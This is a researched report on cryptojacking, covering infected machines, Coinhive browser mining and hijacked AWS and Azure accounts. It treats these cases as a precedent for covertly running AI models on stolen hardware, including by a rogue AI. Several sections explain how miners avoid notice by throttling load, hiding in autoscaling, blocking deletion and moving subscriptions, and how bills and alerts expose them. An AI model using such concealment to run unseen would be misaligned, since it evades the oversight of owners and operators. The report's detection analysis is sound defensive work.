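# Cryptojacking as a Precedent for Covert Use of Stolen Computing Power

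## What cryptojacking is and how it resembles running AI on stolen machines

Cryptojacking is the mining of cryptocurrency on someone else's computer without permission. The owner pays for the electricity and the wear on the hardware, or for the bill if the computer is a rented cloud machine, and whoever planted the mining program, or miner, keeps the coins. Criminals were doing this with Bitcoin on infected home computers in 2011, two years after the currency appeared. *SoK* (Tekiner, Acar and colleagues, 2021), a survey that draws on 42 research papers and 45 major attacks, mentions miners later found on a US Department of Defense server, at an Italian bank, in YouTube advertisements and at a Russian nuclear weapons centre, where the suspects were staff scientists.

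Most malicious software takes or breaks something, but a miner needs only its victim's processor time. Ransomware locks files, and its operators must reveal themselves to collect payment, whereas a miner's revenue is directly proportional to how long it goes undetected, as Tekiner and colleagues point out. The theft is also very wasteful. Sysdig, a cloud security company, estimated in 2022 that each dollar of cryptocurrency mined this way costs the victim an average of $53 in computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Crypto-miners are quietly colonising computers* (2026). Nobody would mine on those terms with their own money, but attackers profit from almost any return because the victim pays for the computing.

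### How mining earns money

A cryptocurrency keeps its record of payments in a chain of blocks, with copies on many computers. Under the system called proof of work, whoever first solves a puzzle that can be solved only by repeated guessing gets to add the next block. The miner takes the contents of the proposed block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a number nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the result meets the target in the network's rules, the block is valid, and the miner's operator collects newly created coins plus the fees on the payments in the block. If not, the miner changes the number it added and tries again.

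A failed guess brings the next one no closer to success, so cleverness doesn't help and only the number of guesses counts. That number per second is the hash rate. If one machine makes *h* guesses per second and the whole network makes *H*, the machine can expect a share *h/H* of all rewards:

expected income per day = (*h/H*) × blocks per day × reward per block

Mining income is proportional to hash rate and running time, so an attacker who runs a miner at half speed to avoid attention earns half as much.

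The formula gives an average, which is misleading for a small miner. Suppose the network adds a block every two minutes, or 720 a day, and one hijacked server makes a millionth of all the guesses. On average, the server will find a block about once every 1,389 days, or nearly four years, and it has about a 77% chance of finding none in its first year. A hijacker who may lose the machine next week can't wait that long. Small miners therefore join a mining pool, a server that hands out work to many machines and shares the reward in proportion to the guesses each has made. Ten thousand machines of this size make 1% of the network's guesses and together find about seven blocks a day. Each machine still earns the same on average, less the pool's fee, but in small, regular amounts. However, every machine has to stay in contact with a server outside the victim's network, and a defender can look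 for that connection.

### Which processors are worth stealing

Ordinary processors were good enough to mine Bitcoin in its early days. Graphics processors then overtook them, and chips built only for Bitcoin mining later overtook graphics processors. A stolen office computer now adds almost nothing to Bitcoin's total computing power, so its expected share of the reward is tiny.

Cryptojackers mostly mine Monero instead, a currency whose developers tried to prevent mining with specialised chips. Its earlier hash function, CryptoNight, relied on the fast cache memory inside a processor. The replacement, RandomX, makes each guess depend on running randomly generated programs that repeatedly read from memory. General-purpose processors are built for that kind of work, and a specialised chip that did it well would closely resemble one. In 2021, Tekiner and colleagues called Monero the only major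 cryptocurrency designed specifically to favour ordinary processors. Monero also hides who paid whom, which makes the proceeds hard to trace.

Graphics processors remain a target because other currencies use hash functions that suit them. A graphics chip does thousands of simple calculations at once, so on these functions it makes far more guesses per second than an ordinary processor. It loses most of that advantage on RandomX. So a thief with access to a mix of machines has a use for nearly all of them, including the graphics processors that companies buy or rent for AI.

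The program that cryptojackers misuse most often is XMRig, an open-source miner that many people run legitimately on their own computers. Elastic Security Labs' *Fake Installers to Monero* describes a single operator, active since at least late 2023, who spreads customised versions of the software that launches XMRig, disguised as installers for other programs. Any one victim's machine may have mined for a much shorter time. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes an intruder who took over an American technology company's cloud account in January 2026 and also used XMRig. The intruder started both ordinary cloud servers and machines that the provider offers for machine-learning work. The wallet that received the coins had taken in 88.89 monero, worth about $41,000, though some of that may have come from other victims.

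### The likeness to running an AI model

A language model consists mainly of its weights, often many billions of numbers set during training. Running the model to produce output is called inference. The computer holds the weights in memory, combines them with the text it has received, and produces a reply a fragment of a word at a time, repeating the calculation for each fragment. The memory and power required depend heavily on the model. In this report, hijacked inference means running a model on hardware without the owner's permission. It resembles cryptojacking because both turn stolen processor time into something of value, and both produce more of that value the longer the program runs. CrowdStrike groups the two together, defining cloud resource hijacking as the unauthorised use of a victim's cloud computing, most commonly for cryptocurrency mining or the abuse of language models.

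The resemblance between cryptojacking and running AI on stolen machines has limits. Every mining guess is worth the same, and a pool pays for it automatically. A model's output is valuable only to someone with a use for it, such as a criminal who sells cheap access or a rogue AI (an AI system that no person or organisation controls) that needs somewhere to run. "Abuse of language models" is also a broad term. Much of it is LLMjacking, in which the thief uses stolen credentials or an unprotected address to reach a model that the victim already pays for or hosts. An LLMjacker doesn't have to supply model weights or find a machine that can hold them. Setting up one's own model on a stolen machine requires both, and is a closer parallel to planting a miner.

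### From a reading to a response

A program that keeps a processor busy for weeks leaves traces, but these help stop it only if an instrument records them, someone notices them, and someone acts on them. A long time can pass between these steps.

Suppose a small company keeps a server for its accounts. At night the processor is busy about 5% of the time. On 3 March an intruder starts a miner, and from then on the processor is busy 90% of the time, day and night. The monitoring software records this every minute but sends an alert only if the server stops responding, which it never does. By 7 April, when an accountant complains that reports are slow to open, the log holds about 50,000 readings that nobody has looked at. A technician opens the graph, sees the jump on 3 March, guesses that a new backup job caused it, and leaves a note for a colleague who is on holiday. The colleague removes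 the miner on 18 April.

The unauthorised program ran for 46 days, a period called the dwell time. Monitoring recorded the unusual load within a minute, but nobody noticed it for five weeks, and acting on it took another eleven days. A rule that raised an alert after several hours of unusual load might have stopped the program on the first day, whereas a more accurate instrument would have made no difference.

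The server is invented, but its problems are common. Tekiner and colleagues explain that security software commonly mistakes a miner for a legitimate but demanding application, because a miner only calculates and sends off the results. GreyNoise (2025), a company that sells information about attacks on internet-facing systems, adds that servers often tolerate heavy use, and that victims notice slow machines and higher costs long before they realise that someone is using the machines for mining. The technician likewise saw the jump but got the cause wrong.

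The volume of data makes intrusions even harder to notice. CrowdStrike sells security software and a service in which analysts search customers' systems for intruders. According to CrowdStrike, that service analyses 7 trillion recorded events a day, which its systems reduce to more than 14 million leads a day, and it sends customers more than 36,000 notifications a year. That is roughly one notification for every 140,000 leads. The ratio shows how little of the recorded activity reaches someone who could act on it, and the customer still has to respond. It isn't a rate of missed attacks, since most leads presumably deserve no notification because many will be harmless and others will concern the same intrusion.

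Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, reported that more than half of high-severity incidents at organisations in 2025 went unnoticed for over 90 days, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского»: в 2025 году свыше половины инцидентов высокой критичности в организациях* (2026). The figure covers serious incidents in general, so it doesn't show how long miners in particular go undetected, but the accountant's five-week delay seems fairly unremarkable by comparison.

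### How common cryptojacking is

Nobody has a complete count of hijacked computers. The available figures come from security companies, each of which counts only what its own products or sensors detect and can gain sales when the figures worry people.

GreyNoise put the rise in cloud cryptojacking in 2025 at roughly 20%. Hindustan Times repeated the figure as a rise in cryptojacking of every kind, which is more than GreyNoise claimed. The figure is also poorly supported, because GreyNoise published it in early November, before the year was over, and gave neither a method nor a source. The company does directly observe the unsolicited traffic that reaches its own sensors (GreyNoise, 2026). For August to October 2025, it reported a clear increase in attempts to break into web servers and install miners through flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The sensors can't show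 how many such attempts succeeded elsewhere.

CrowdStrike (2026) announced in August that "cloud-conscious eCrime activity" had risen by 171%, in a report covering July 2025 to June 2026. The phrase means financially motivated crime by people who know how cloud systems work. It includes mining, the theft of credentials and digital assets, and the abuse of language models, so mining alone may have grown faster than 171% or hardly at all. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) warns against comparing the number directly with the 136% figure CrowdStrike reported a year earlier, which covered all cloud intrusions and compared half a year with a full one.

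Kaspersky's count is narrower and easier to interpret, and it shows the opposite trend. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* reports that miners attacked the computers of 213,003 users between April and June 2026. That is about 24% fewer than the 279,630 users reported for the same months a year earlier in *IT threat evolution in Q2 2025. Non-mobile statistics*. The number of new miner variants rose from 2,245 to 6,067 between the same two quarters, but a variant is just an altered version of a program, and one operator can produce many. The count of users covers only Kaspersky customers who have agreed to share data, so part of the fall could come from changes in who those customers are.

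These figures don't necessarily conflict, because mining could be growing on cloud servers while shrinking on computers that have antivirus software. Security companies do disagree about which machines attackers prefer. GreyNoise says they prefer internet-facing servers, which are powerful and always on. Alex Delamotte of SentinelOne told Hindustan Times that personal laptops and phones have replaced corporate servers as the prime targets, because Monero has gained in value and such devices can mine it. Kaspersky's falling count is only weak evidence against her view, because it excludes unprotected laptops. Cryptocurrency prices may also explain some of the changes in these figures. GreyNoise tied the increase in late 2025 to a high Bitcoin price, and cryptocurrencies have lost value in 2026. Bitcoin's price is only a rough guide, though, because most hijacked processors mine Monero.

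On balance, the evidence supports saying that cryptojacking is common and still active in 2026, but it doesn't support a growth rate. Victim counts also leave out miners that nobody has discovered, which is a serious gap when the subject is concealment. Still, the mining record covers more than a decade of cases in which people ran a demanding program on other people's machines, tried to go unnoticed, and were found out through a bill, a slow server, a connection or a rival. Hijacked inference has a much shorter history. If someone kept a model running on stolen hardware for weeks or months, how clearly would it show up in monitoring data, and would the people who are supposed to check that data notice?

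## Mining inside web browsers

Between 2017 and 2019, many cryptojackers put miners on web pages instead of installing them on victims' computers. The miner ran on the computer of anyone who opened the page, but only while the page stayed open. According to *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?* (2020), more than 10 million web users a month fell victim before Coinhive, the main supplier of such miners, closed in March 2019. Browser mining therefore shows what someone can earn from a huge number of weak hosts (computers that run the unauthorised program) when each is available for only a few minutes.

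### How a web page mines

Most web pages contain scripts, small programs that the browser downloads and runs without asking the visitor. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues, 2018) describes how mining pages use the same mechanism. The page loads a mining script along with a site key, which identifies the account the mining pool should pay. The script connects to the pool, receives the contents of a proposed block, and starts several guessing processes in the background, usually one for each processor core. The guessing runs in WebAssembly, a code format that browsers run much faster than ordinary scripts.

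A laptop will almost never find a block, so the pool sets it an easier target. Suppose one guess in 256 meets this target. The browser reports only those guesses, and the pool credits the account with 256 guesses for each report. The pool can check a report with one calculation, so it doesn't have to trust the visitor's computer. When the visitor closes the tab, the guessing stops, and no program remains to restart it. The pool loses almost nothing, because each guess is independent of the others.

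### Coinhive from launch to abuse

Programmers had written browser miners for Bitcoin by 2011, but specialised chips soon made them pointless. Monero, which ordinary processors can mine competitively, revived the idea. *A first look at browser-based cryptojacking* (Eskandari, Leoutsarakos and colleagues, 2018) dates the launch of Coinhive to 14 September 2017. Coinhive offered website owners an alternative to advertising. It supplied the script, ran the mining pool, paid the owner 70% of the proceeds and kept 30%.

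The site owner could limit how much of a visitor's processor the script used. Without a limit, it used all of it, and in the first few days some visitors reported processors running at 100%. Three days after the launch, users found the miner on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site that hadn't told them about it. They complained, and the operators removed it after describing it as a short test, according to TechSpot's *Coinhive, the browser-based cryptomining service loved by hackers, is closing down*. However, Eskandari and colleagues cite a poll in which many users accepted background mining in exchange for pages without advertisements.

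Ad blockers began to stop Coinhive's script within a week of its launch. In October Coinhive released AuthedMine, a version that asked visitors for permission first, but far fewer sites used it.

Meanwhile, intruders were adding the original script to other people's sites. In October 2017 they put it on PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, where it stayed for at least four hours. In February 2018 they tampered with Browsealoud, a plugin that reads web pages aloud, which put a miner on about 4,200 sites at once, including that of the UK's data protection regulator. Krebs on Security (2018), a security news site, reported that Coinhive mostly ignored complaints unless they came from the owner of the hacked site. When Coinhive did act, it cancelled the abuser's site key, but Troy Mursch, a security researcher who tracked the service, said the script kept mining on the hacked site. Coinhive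 also had little financial reason to be strict, since it kept its 30% whether or not a site had consented.

### How many sites mined, and what they earned

Browser miners are easier to count than most malicious software because a website has to send the mining code to every visitor, including a researcher's automated browser. Musch and colleagues used such a browser to visit the front pages of the million most popular sites, as ranked by the traffic-measurement company Alexa. It spent a few seconds on each page checking for heavy processor use by a single function, for WebAssembly, or for at least as many background processes as the computer appeared to have cores. It found at least one of these signs on 4,627 sites.

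The researchers then measured those sites for 30 seconds without touching the page, when a normal site should be idle. On 1,939 of them, or about 1 in 500, a single function still used at least 10% of the processor, and they classed these sites as active miners. They used features of the confirmed scripts to find 567 more sites with a miner that hadn't run during the test, often because it was broken or needed a click to start, bringing the total to 2,506.

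In *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining*, Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues (2018) put the share much lower, at under 0.08%. They covered 138 million domains at about the same time, nearly all of them outside the Alexa list. For most domains, they only compared the first part of the page's text with a public list of known mining scripts, without running the page.

However, Rüth and colleagues also opened the Alexa sites in a real browser and found only 737 miners. The two teams' results seem to have differed before either team decided what counted as a miner, since Rüth and colleagues found WebAssembly of any kind on 796 Alexa sites and Musch and colleagues found it on 2,477. Waiting time is a likely cause, because some miners start late or appear only on some visits, so a short look misses them. Rüth and colleagues gave a page up to 15 seconds to load and left within about five seconds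 of that, whereas Musch and colleagues allowed 30 seconds and then watched for about eight more. The higher count is probably closer to the truth, because Musch and colleagues sorted the scripts they found into 23 groups of similar code and confirmed a miner in a sample from every group.

Few of these sites earned much. Musch and colleagues estimated each site's revenue from its estimated traffic, Coinhive's payout rate and a typical speed of 80 guesses per second. The average site earned about $5.80 a day from about 25,000 visitors, who stayed for roughly three minutes. The most profitable one, with 1.3 million daily visitors, could make about $340 a day. These figures are probably too high, because they appear to assume that every visitor's processor mined at full speed, and most sites set a limit.

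Advertising paid websites more than mining did. By the same method, the video site Pornhub could have made about $50,000 a day from mining on its visitors' computers, compared with $81,000 from showing each visitor one advertisement at a typical rate. In *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking*, Saad, Khormali and Mohaisen (2018) also considered the processor time and battery charge that mining used on visitors' devices, and concluded that it was not a practical replacement for advertising.

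### What gave browser miners away

A miner that uses the whole processor makes the fan loud and the page slow, and the owner of the computer is usually sitting in front of it. Site operators therefore had to give up some income to avoid being noticed, as miners on servers do. Eskandari and colleagues reported that most scripts found in the first months used around 25% of the processor. In the later crawl by Musch and colleagues, the most common level was 50–70%, and about 5% of sites started more guessing processes than the processor could handle. Even when Musch and colleagues set Coinhive's script to use 1% of a test machine's processor, the load never fell below 20%, because the script never paused for more than two seconds.

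Visitors who noticed nothing could still use a blocklist, which stops the browser from loading scripts from known mining addresses or with known file names. Musch and colleagues tested three popular blocklists against their 2,506 sites, and even the best missed 1,104. Rüth and colleagues found that a widely used list called NoCoin missed 82% of the Alexa sites on which they had identified mining code. It also raised many false alarms, as only 129 of the 993 Alexa sites it flagged had such code.

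The lists missed so many miners because an operator can change an address or a file name without changing the miner. Musch and colleagues found 940 sites that used Coinhive's pool but hadn't fetched the script from Coinhive's server. Another miner had the same file name as Bootstrap, a popular web design toolkit, so blocking that name would have broken many harmless sites. On 315 sites built with the free service uCoz, the miner loaded with an advertising banner on a visitor's first visit and then didn't load again for 12 hours, so anyone who reloaded the page to investigate wouldn't have found it. The researchers connected these sites because they all ran the same code.

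Rüth and colleagues found up to 5.7 times as many miners by comparing WebAssembly code as the public lists did. The outer scripts varied, but the WebAssembly inside was nearly identical on almost every site because most operators had adapted Coinhive's. A determined operator could still rewrite this code, and Musch and colleagues concluded that only prolonged, heavy processor use would reliably expose someone who was trying to hide. They suggested that browsers limit each tab's total processor time, and slow the tab or warn the user when it reaches the limit.

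Mining was harder to detect from outside the computer. Sachan, Agarwal and Shukla (2022), in *DNS based In-Browser Cryptojacking Detection*, tried to identify mining sites from the requests computers send to look up web addresses. Their best method caught 59.5% of the known mining domains.

The protection available to ordinary users still looks poor. *Performance analysis of common browser extensions for cryptojacking detection* (Tanana, 2025) tested five Chrome extensions that claim to stop cryptojacking on 373 mining sites. Tanana started with 3,986 addresses from two databases of such sites. Only 553 still responded, and a detection program from Tanana's earlier research confirmed mining on 373 of them. MinerBlock did best, blocking 101 sites (27%). Two others blocked six and five, and AdGuard and CoinEater blocked none.

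The two zeros may understate what those extensions blocked. Tanana judged each extension by whether the page loaded or an alert appeared, but an ad blocker can remove a script silently and let the rest of the page load. Measuring processor use with each extension switched on would have been a better test. MinerBlock's 27% is also uncertain, since nobody independently checked that all 373 sites were mining.

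### Why the boom ended

In February 2019 Coinhive announced that it would close on 8 March because browser mining was no longer "economically viable". Its notice, quoted in The Hacker News (2019), said that Monero had lost over 85% of its value within a year. It also said that Coinhive's hash rate had dropped by over 50% after Monero's last hard fork, a change in the currency's rules that every miner has to adopt. Another hard fork was due on 9 March.

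The fall in price alone would have ruined most operators. With the same traffic and payout rate, an 85% fall would cut the average site's earnings from $5.80 a day to about 87 cents. Losing half the hash rate as well would cut them to about 44 cents.

Coinhive didn't explain the drop in its hash rate. The hard fork may have caused part of it, because an old copy of a miner is useless once the rules change. Better blocking probably contributed too. Avast, an antivirus company, told BetaNews that it had begun to block all mining by default the year before. Eskandari and colleagues had already noticed that the spread of Coinhive's script slowed in late 2017, when ad blockers and organisations started to block it. The timing suggests that blocking caused the slowdown, but early interest might have faded then anyway.

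Coinhive's closure then cut off most of the remaining sites at once, whether or not their owners did anything. *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?* rechecked 2,770 sites that an earlier study had caught mining and found that 99% had stopped. The rest ran eight different scripts, and a search for those scripts turned up 632 mining sites. The closure can't account for all of the 99%, since some sites would have stopped earlier. In 2018, Saad and colleagues had found that 11% of the mining sites in their own collection were already inactive. Anyone who wanted to continue could have switched to one of several rival services, but the boom didn't return, which suggests that low income mattered more than the loss of one supplier.

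### What many short visits were worth

Eskandari and colleagues obtained the accounts of one large Coinhive user, a company that ran the miner on more than 11,000 parked domains (registered web addresses with no real site behind them). Over about three months, these pages received 105,580 visits averaging 24 seconds each, and the company earned $7.69. The visits add up to about 704 hours of mining, equal to one computer running continuously for 29 days.

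Coinhive as a whole was much bigger, but the income per computer was still tiny. Rüth and colleagues requested new work from its pool every half-second for four weeks and matched the replies to the blocks that later appeared in Monero's chain. They found that Coinhive mined about 8.5 of the 720 blocks added each day, worth roughly $150,000 a month, and estimated that this required 58,000 to 292,000 browsers mining at once. One browser mining continuously for a month would therefore have brought in about $0.50 to $2.60 before Coinhive took its share. At three minutes a visit, that much mining took 14,400 visits.

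One server that mined unnoticed for the month would have served the same purpose without that turnover. Mining also suits short visits unusually well, because a browser can start guessing within seconds and the pool can use every guess. A computer has to load a language model's weights, often many gigabytes, before the model can produce any text, so a computer that is available for only three minutes would be worth even less to someone running AI on stolen machines than to a miner.

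## Hijacked cloud accounts and the bills that expose them

Someone who steals the login to a company's cloud account can rent hundreds of machines in the company's name and keep them until somebody shuts them down, whereas a mining web page could use a visitor's processor for only a few minutes. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure let customers start machines within minutes and charge for the time each one runs. Those charges give the customer a record of the theft, which visitors to a mining web page never had.

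### Ten minutes from login to mining

*GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a mining campaign against AWS customers that AWS began to detect on 2 November 2025. The intruder had valid credentials with nearly full administrator powers and exploited no flaw in AWS's systems. AWS doesn't explain how the credentials leaked. In similar attacks on Azure customers, Microsoft found that nearly all the hijacked accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Microsoft saw no sign that anyone had guessed the passwords and suspected that most had already leaked.

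The AWS intruder used automated scripts that first looked up each account's quotas, the limits on how much computing a customer may use at once. The scripts then sent several requests to start machines, using a test option that checks permission without starting anything. These tests cost nothing and left no machines for anyone to notice, but AWS's activity logs record them. AWS suggests that customers who rarely use the option treat any use of it as an early warning.

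The intruder had miners running within ten minutes of first gaining access. Some ran in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run, and in some accounts the intruder created more than 50 clusters to run these containers. The intruder also set up 14 groups of virtual machines that grow automatically, each with a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999. That made an initial target of 280 machines and a theoretical maximum of 13,986, though quotas would have stopped most accounts far short of that. The intruder set some groups to use machines with graphics processors or machine-learning chips, and others to use ordinary machines. Once the groups could grow no further, the intruder started more machines directly to use up the remaining quota.

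The intruder made little effort to limit the load, and the script inside the container used every processor core. A newly rented cloud machine has nobody sitting in front of it, unlike a laptop with a mining web page open. An intruder who expects to lose the account within days also earns more by mining as fast as possible until then. Microsoft observes that cloud miners have to start machines very quickly to make an attack profitable. In one case it studied, an intruder worked through several regions (data centre locations) and started all the machines within three hours.

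### Detection and removal

GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, detected these miners before anyone needed to check a bill. It raised alerts because the intruder logged in from an unusual network and location, made requests that were unusual for those accounts, and connected machines to known mining addresses. AWS's engineers then recognised similar techniques in several customers' accounts and concluded that the attacks were one coordinated campaign.

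AWS calls its detection "highly effective", but it is also promoting the product. On 2 December, a month after the campaign began, AWS announced the feature that combines separate warnings about virtual machines and containers into one critical alert (*Amazon GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection now supports Amazon EC2 and Amazon ECS*, 2025). Customers attacked in the first weeks may therefore have had to connect the warnings themselves.

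AWS also doesn't give the number of victims, the total cost or the typical time between alert and removal, though it has good evidence of how quickly mining began. The container image, the file from which the miners started, was downloaded more than 100,000 times, but that isn't a count of victims, because one account with 50 clusters, each running ten copies, could produce 500 downloads. In December, The Hacker News (2025) reported that the campaign was still under way despite having been detected.

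The intruder had switched on a setting meant to prevent accidental deletion, so a customer had to switch it off before deleting the mining machines. The setting could also disrupt automatic clean-up tools. The intruder had created a small program that anyone on the internet could run, and a new user with permission to send email, apparently for phishing. A customer who deleted only the miners would have left both in place.

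### Quotas, regions and machine types

Some evidence can appear before the first charge. Microsoft says unexpected quota increases are among the first things its investigators look for. Providers review requests for increases, and some require a support ticket, so asking is risky for an intruder. In some attacks, the increase came up to a month before the machines started, which would have given the customer that much warning if someone knew which increases the company had requested.

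Intruders who can't raise a quota use whatever capacity is available, often in several regions. Microsoft has seen bursts of failed requests as these intruders try one type of machine after another. It has also seen users start machines for the first time, and machines appear in regions the customer doesn't normally use. A single login can be enough for a large operation. According to SC Media, Microsoft found that a group it calls Storm-1977, which targeted cloud customers in education, used one guest account to create more than 200 mining containers.

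Graphics processors are especially conspicuous in an account that has never used them, but cloud miners want them for their speed. Microsoft compared the three models that intruders abused most, using a currency derived from Ethereum at its February 2023 mining difficulty. Nvidia's A100 made 175 million guesses per second, about seven times as many as the cheaper T4. A company that trains or runs AI models may start such machines every day, so a few more would attract much less attention there than at an accounting firm.

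### How a budget alert works

The provider multiplies each machine's running time by its price and adds the result to the month's charges. The charges appear in the customer's records after some delay, and the invoice usually comes after the month ends. To be warned before then, a customer can set a budget alert, which sends a message when the month's total passes a chosen amount.

Suppose a company normally spends $10,000 in a 30-day month and sets an alert at $12,000. At the start of the fourth day, an intruder starts mining on 280 machines that cost $1 an hour each. The mining adds $6,720 a day to the usual $333, and the month's total passes $12,000 after about 37 hours. If charges take 12 hours to appear, the alert goes out after about 49 hours, by which time the mining has cost nearly $14,000. Without an alert, the mining could continue until the end of the month and cost about $181,000.

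The same alert takes much longer to catch a smaller theft. If an intruder started 20 machines, they would add $480 a day, and the alert would go off after two weeks. One machine would add $648 by the end of the month and never trigger it. A strict quota limits the loss, but it can also keep the theft small enough to go unnoticed for longer.

Large customers have a similar problem. If a company spends $1 million a month and also sets its alert 20% above normal, even the 280 machines won't trigger it, because they bring the total to only $1.18 million. Separate alerts for each region and type of machine would help, since any charge is suspicious in a region the company never uses.

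### Where the 53-to-1 ratio comes from

*The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) explains how Sysdig arrived at its figure of $53 in victim costs for each dollar mined. Its researchers examined TeamTNT, a cloud attacker that may be just one person, and recovered ten of its Monero wallets. They traced about 40 monero to its activities, worth roughly $8,100 at prices from around April 2022. They then mined on rented AWS machines of various sizes and found a median cost of about $11,000 per monero. At that rate, mining 40 monero would cost about $440,000, close to the $430,000 that Sysdig published, which is about 53 times $8,100.

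One coin cost about $11,000 to mine and sold for a little over $200, so the ratio of cost to revenue would be about the same whether TeamTNT had mined 40 coins or 4,000. Any wallets that Sysdig missed would add to the total damage without changing the ratio. A higher Monero price would lower it, if the computing needed for each coin stayed the same. Lang found that the price of machines rose roughly in line with their number of processors, so using larger ones wouldn't lower the ratio much.

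Lang writes that the victims in effect "are billed" the $430,000, but Sysdig never collected their bills. TeamTNT often broke into servers that companies were already running. If a company rents a server around the clock at a fixed hourly price, a miner can use all of its idle processor time without raising the rent. For those victims, the $430,000 is better understood as the rental value of the computing TeamTNT used. It would resemble an actual bill only where TeamTNT had started new machines.

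At 53 to 1, a miner who runs up a $500,000 bill earns about $9,400 in coins. The ratio also helps explain why cloud miners take so many machines at once. The single machine in the budget example would earn about $12 in 27 days, which is hardly worth stealing a login for. Someone who wanted a machine for another purpose, such as running a language model, might be satisfied with one.

### Why the Nebraska case had a much lower ratio

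Charles O. Parks III, of Omaha, Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million of cloud computing between January and August 2021 and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. He opened numerous accounts with two providers under various names and company affiliations, then left the bills unpaid, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, a release by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. Prosecutors called this cryptojacking, although Parks hijacked no one's account and the providers themselves bore the loss. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

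The type of machine probably explains much of the difference between the two ratios. Sysdig measured the cost of mining Monero on ordinary processors. Parks mined ether and litecoin as well as Monero, and prosecutors alleged that he repeatedly asked one provider for expensive machines with graphics processors. Such processors could mine ether efficiently at the time. Lang also says that graphics processors would have been more lucrative for cloud attackers, but that most cloud machines don't have them.

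The ratio also depends on the price of ether, which rose steeply while Parks was mining, so the same work produced more valuable coins. Prosecutors didn't specify in their releases whether "nearly $1 million" was the value of the coins when he mined them or when he sold them, which could change the ratio considerably. Their figure does have one advantage over Sysdig's, because it compares computing that one person obtained with coins that the same person mined. Sysdig had to estimate the computing from its own tests.

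Neither ratio works as a general rule. At the Nebraska ratio, a miner who ran up a $500,000 bill would earn about $143,000, 15 times as much as at Sysdig's. Parks's results would also be hard to repeat today, because Ethereum stopped using proof of work in September 2022 and graphics processors can no longer mine ether.

### When large charges don't stop the mining

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) lost roughly $500,000 to cryptojacking in autumn 2024, according to documents described in FedScoop's *Even the US government can fall victim to cryptojacking*. An intruder guessed the password of an administrator account in a test environment, used it to create a second account, and mined on the agency's Azure service with both. Microsoft told the agency about the break-in. Only afterwards did the agency begin continuously monitoring security alerts from its cloud system. It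 also deleted the accounts used in the attack and required multi-factor authentication for all the others.

FedScoop doesn't report how long the mining lasted, which machines the intruder used or how much the intruder earned, so the $9,400 implied by Sysdig's ratio only illustrates what the earnings might have been. The charges may not have stood out much. In *Cloud Computing* (2024), the USAID Office of Inspector General reported that agency officials put cloud spending at $47.6 million. If that was a year's spending, the mining added about 1% to it, or an eighth of an average month's bill. A small company would notice an extra half a million dollars, but someone at USAID would have had to examine the charges in detail to spot it.

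Automatic scaling makes a hijacked account harder to spot from its bill. Many companies let the provider add and remove machines as demand changes, so their spending varies from day to day. An online shop that triples its machines before a holiday might mistake a miner's machines for part of the rush. The intruder in the AWS campaign used the same scaling tools that legitimate customers use. A sudden increase still shows on the bill, but someone has to check whether the company's own work explains it.

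Some intruders also limit what the customer can see of the account. Microsoft has seen them move a subscription, the unit under which Azure groups a customer's machines, into an organisation that the intruder controls. Some activity records stay with the subscription, but others build up in the new organisation, where the customer's investigators may not be able to read them. However, the move requires extensive permissions, and Microsoft lists it among the events that trigger an alert.

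Parks was the customer, so he could defeat the billing signal more directly, by explaining away his usage and replacing suspended accounts. The providers noticed his questionable data usage and growing unpaid balances and asked him about both. He told one of them that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once. *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), the same office's earlier release, adds that he persuaded the providers to defer some of his bills. Prosecutors also alleged that when one provider suspended an account for non-payment and fraud, he was using a new one within a day.

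In an earlier fraud case involving even more computing, prosecutors alleged that Ho Jun Jia, a citizen of Singapore, used more than $5 million of unpaid cloud computing for mining between October 2017 and February 2018. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, in *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, he posed as a California video game developer and used stolen identities and credit card details. The Block's *DOJ charges cryptocurrency miner for stealing $5M worth of computing power* (2019) reported that he was allegedly, for a short time, one of AWS's largest users of data by volume. A provider can hardly overlook a user of that size, but it may have little reason to object while it expects to be paid. Other miners use free accounts, so they don't need stolen credit cards.

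### Mining on an AI gateway

A miner can also avoid a telltale rise in the bill by using a machine that the customer already rents. In June 2026, Darktrace, a British security company, found mining on an AWS machine named LiteLLM-Proxy. The machine appeared to serve as an AI gateway, a system that passes requests from employees and programs to language models and controls who may use which model. It had permission to use Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models on Amazon's hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reported the case on 9 July.

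The intruder mined on the gateway machine. Nothing suggests that the intruder started new machines, so the mining may have added little or nothing to the bill. Network traffic exposed the mining. According to Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, the machine downloaded 3.42 megabytes from an outside address that appeared to host the miner XMRig, and within minutes it began connecting repeatedly to a mining pool. The connections used the same encrypted channel as ordinary web traffic, but their destination and number were suspicious, and no comparable activity appeared elsewhere. Darktrace alerted the customer, and the machine shut down before the company published its findings, perhaps soon after the alert.

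Darktrace couldn't establish how the intruder got in. The machine accepted remote login attempts from the whole internet and had received many, so the intruder could plausibly have guessed a password, but the records don't confirm a successful login. The next day, someone used a different account in the same AWS environment from an address in Vietnam and tried to list and run Bedrock models. Those attempts failed, and Darktrace found too little evidence to link them to the miner. The case is therefore a confirmed example of mining on an AI gateway, but not of stolen access to the models behind it.

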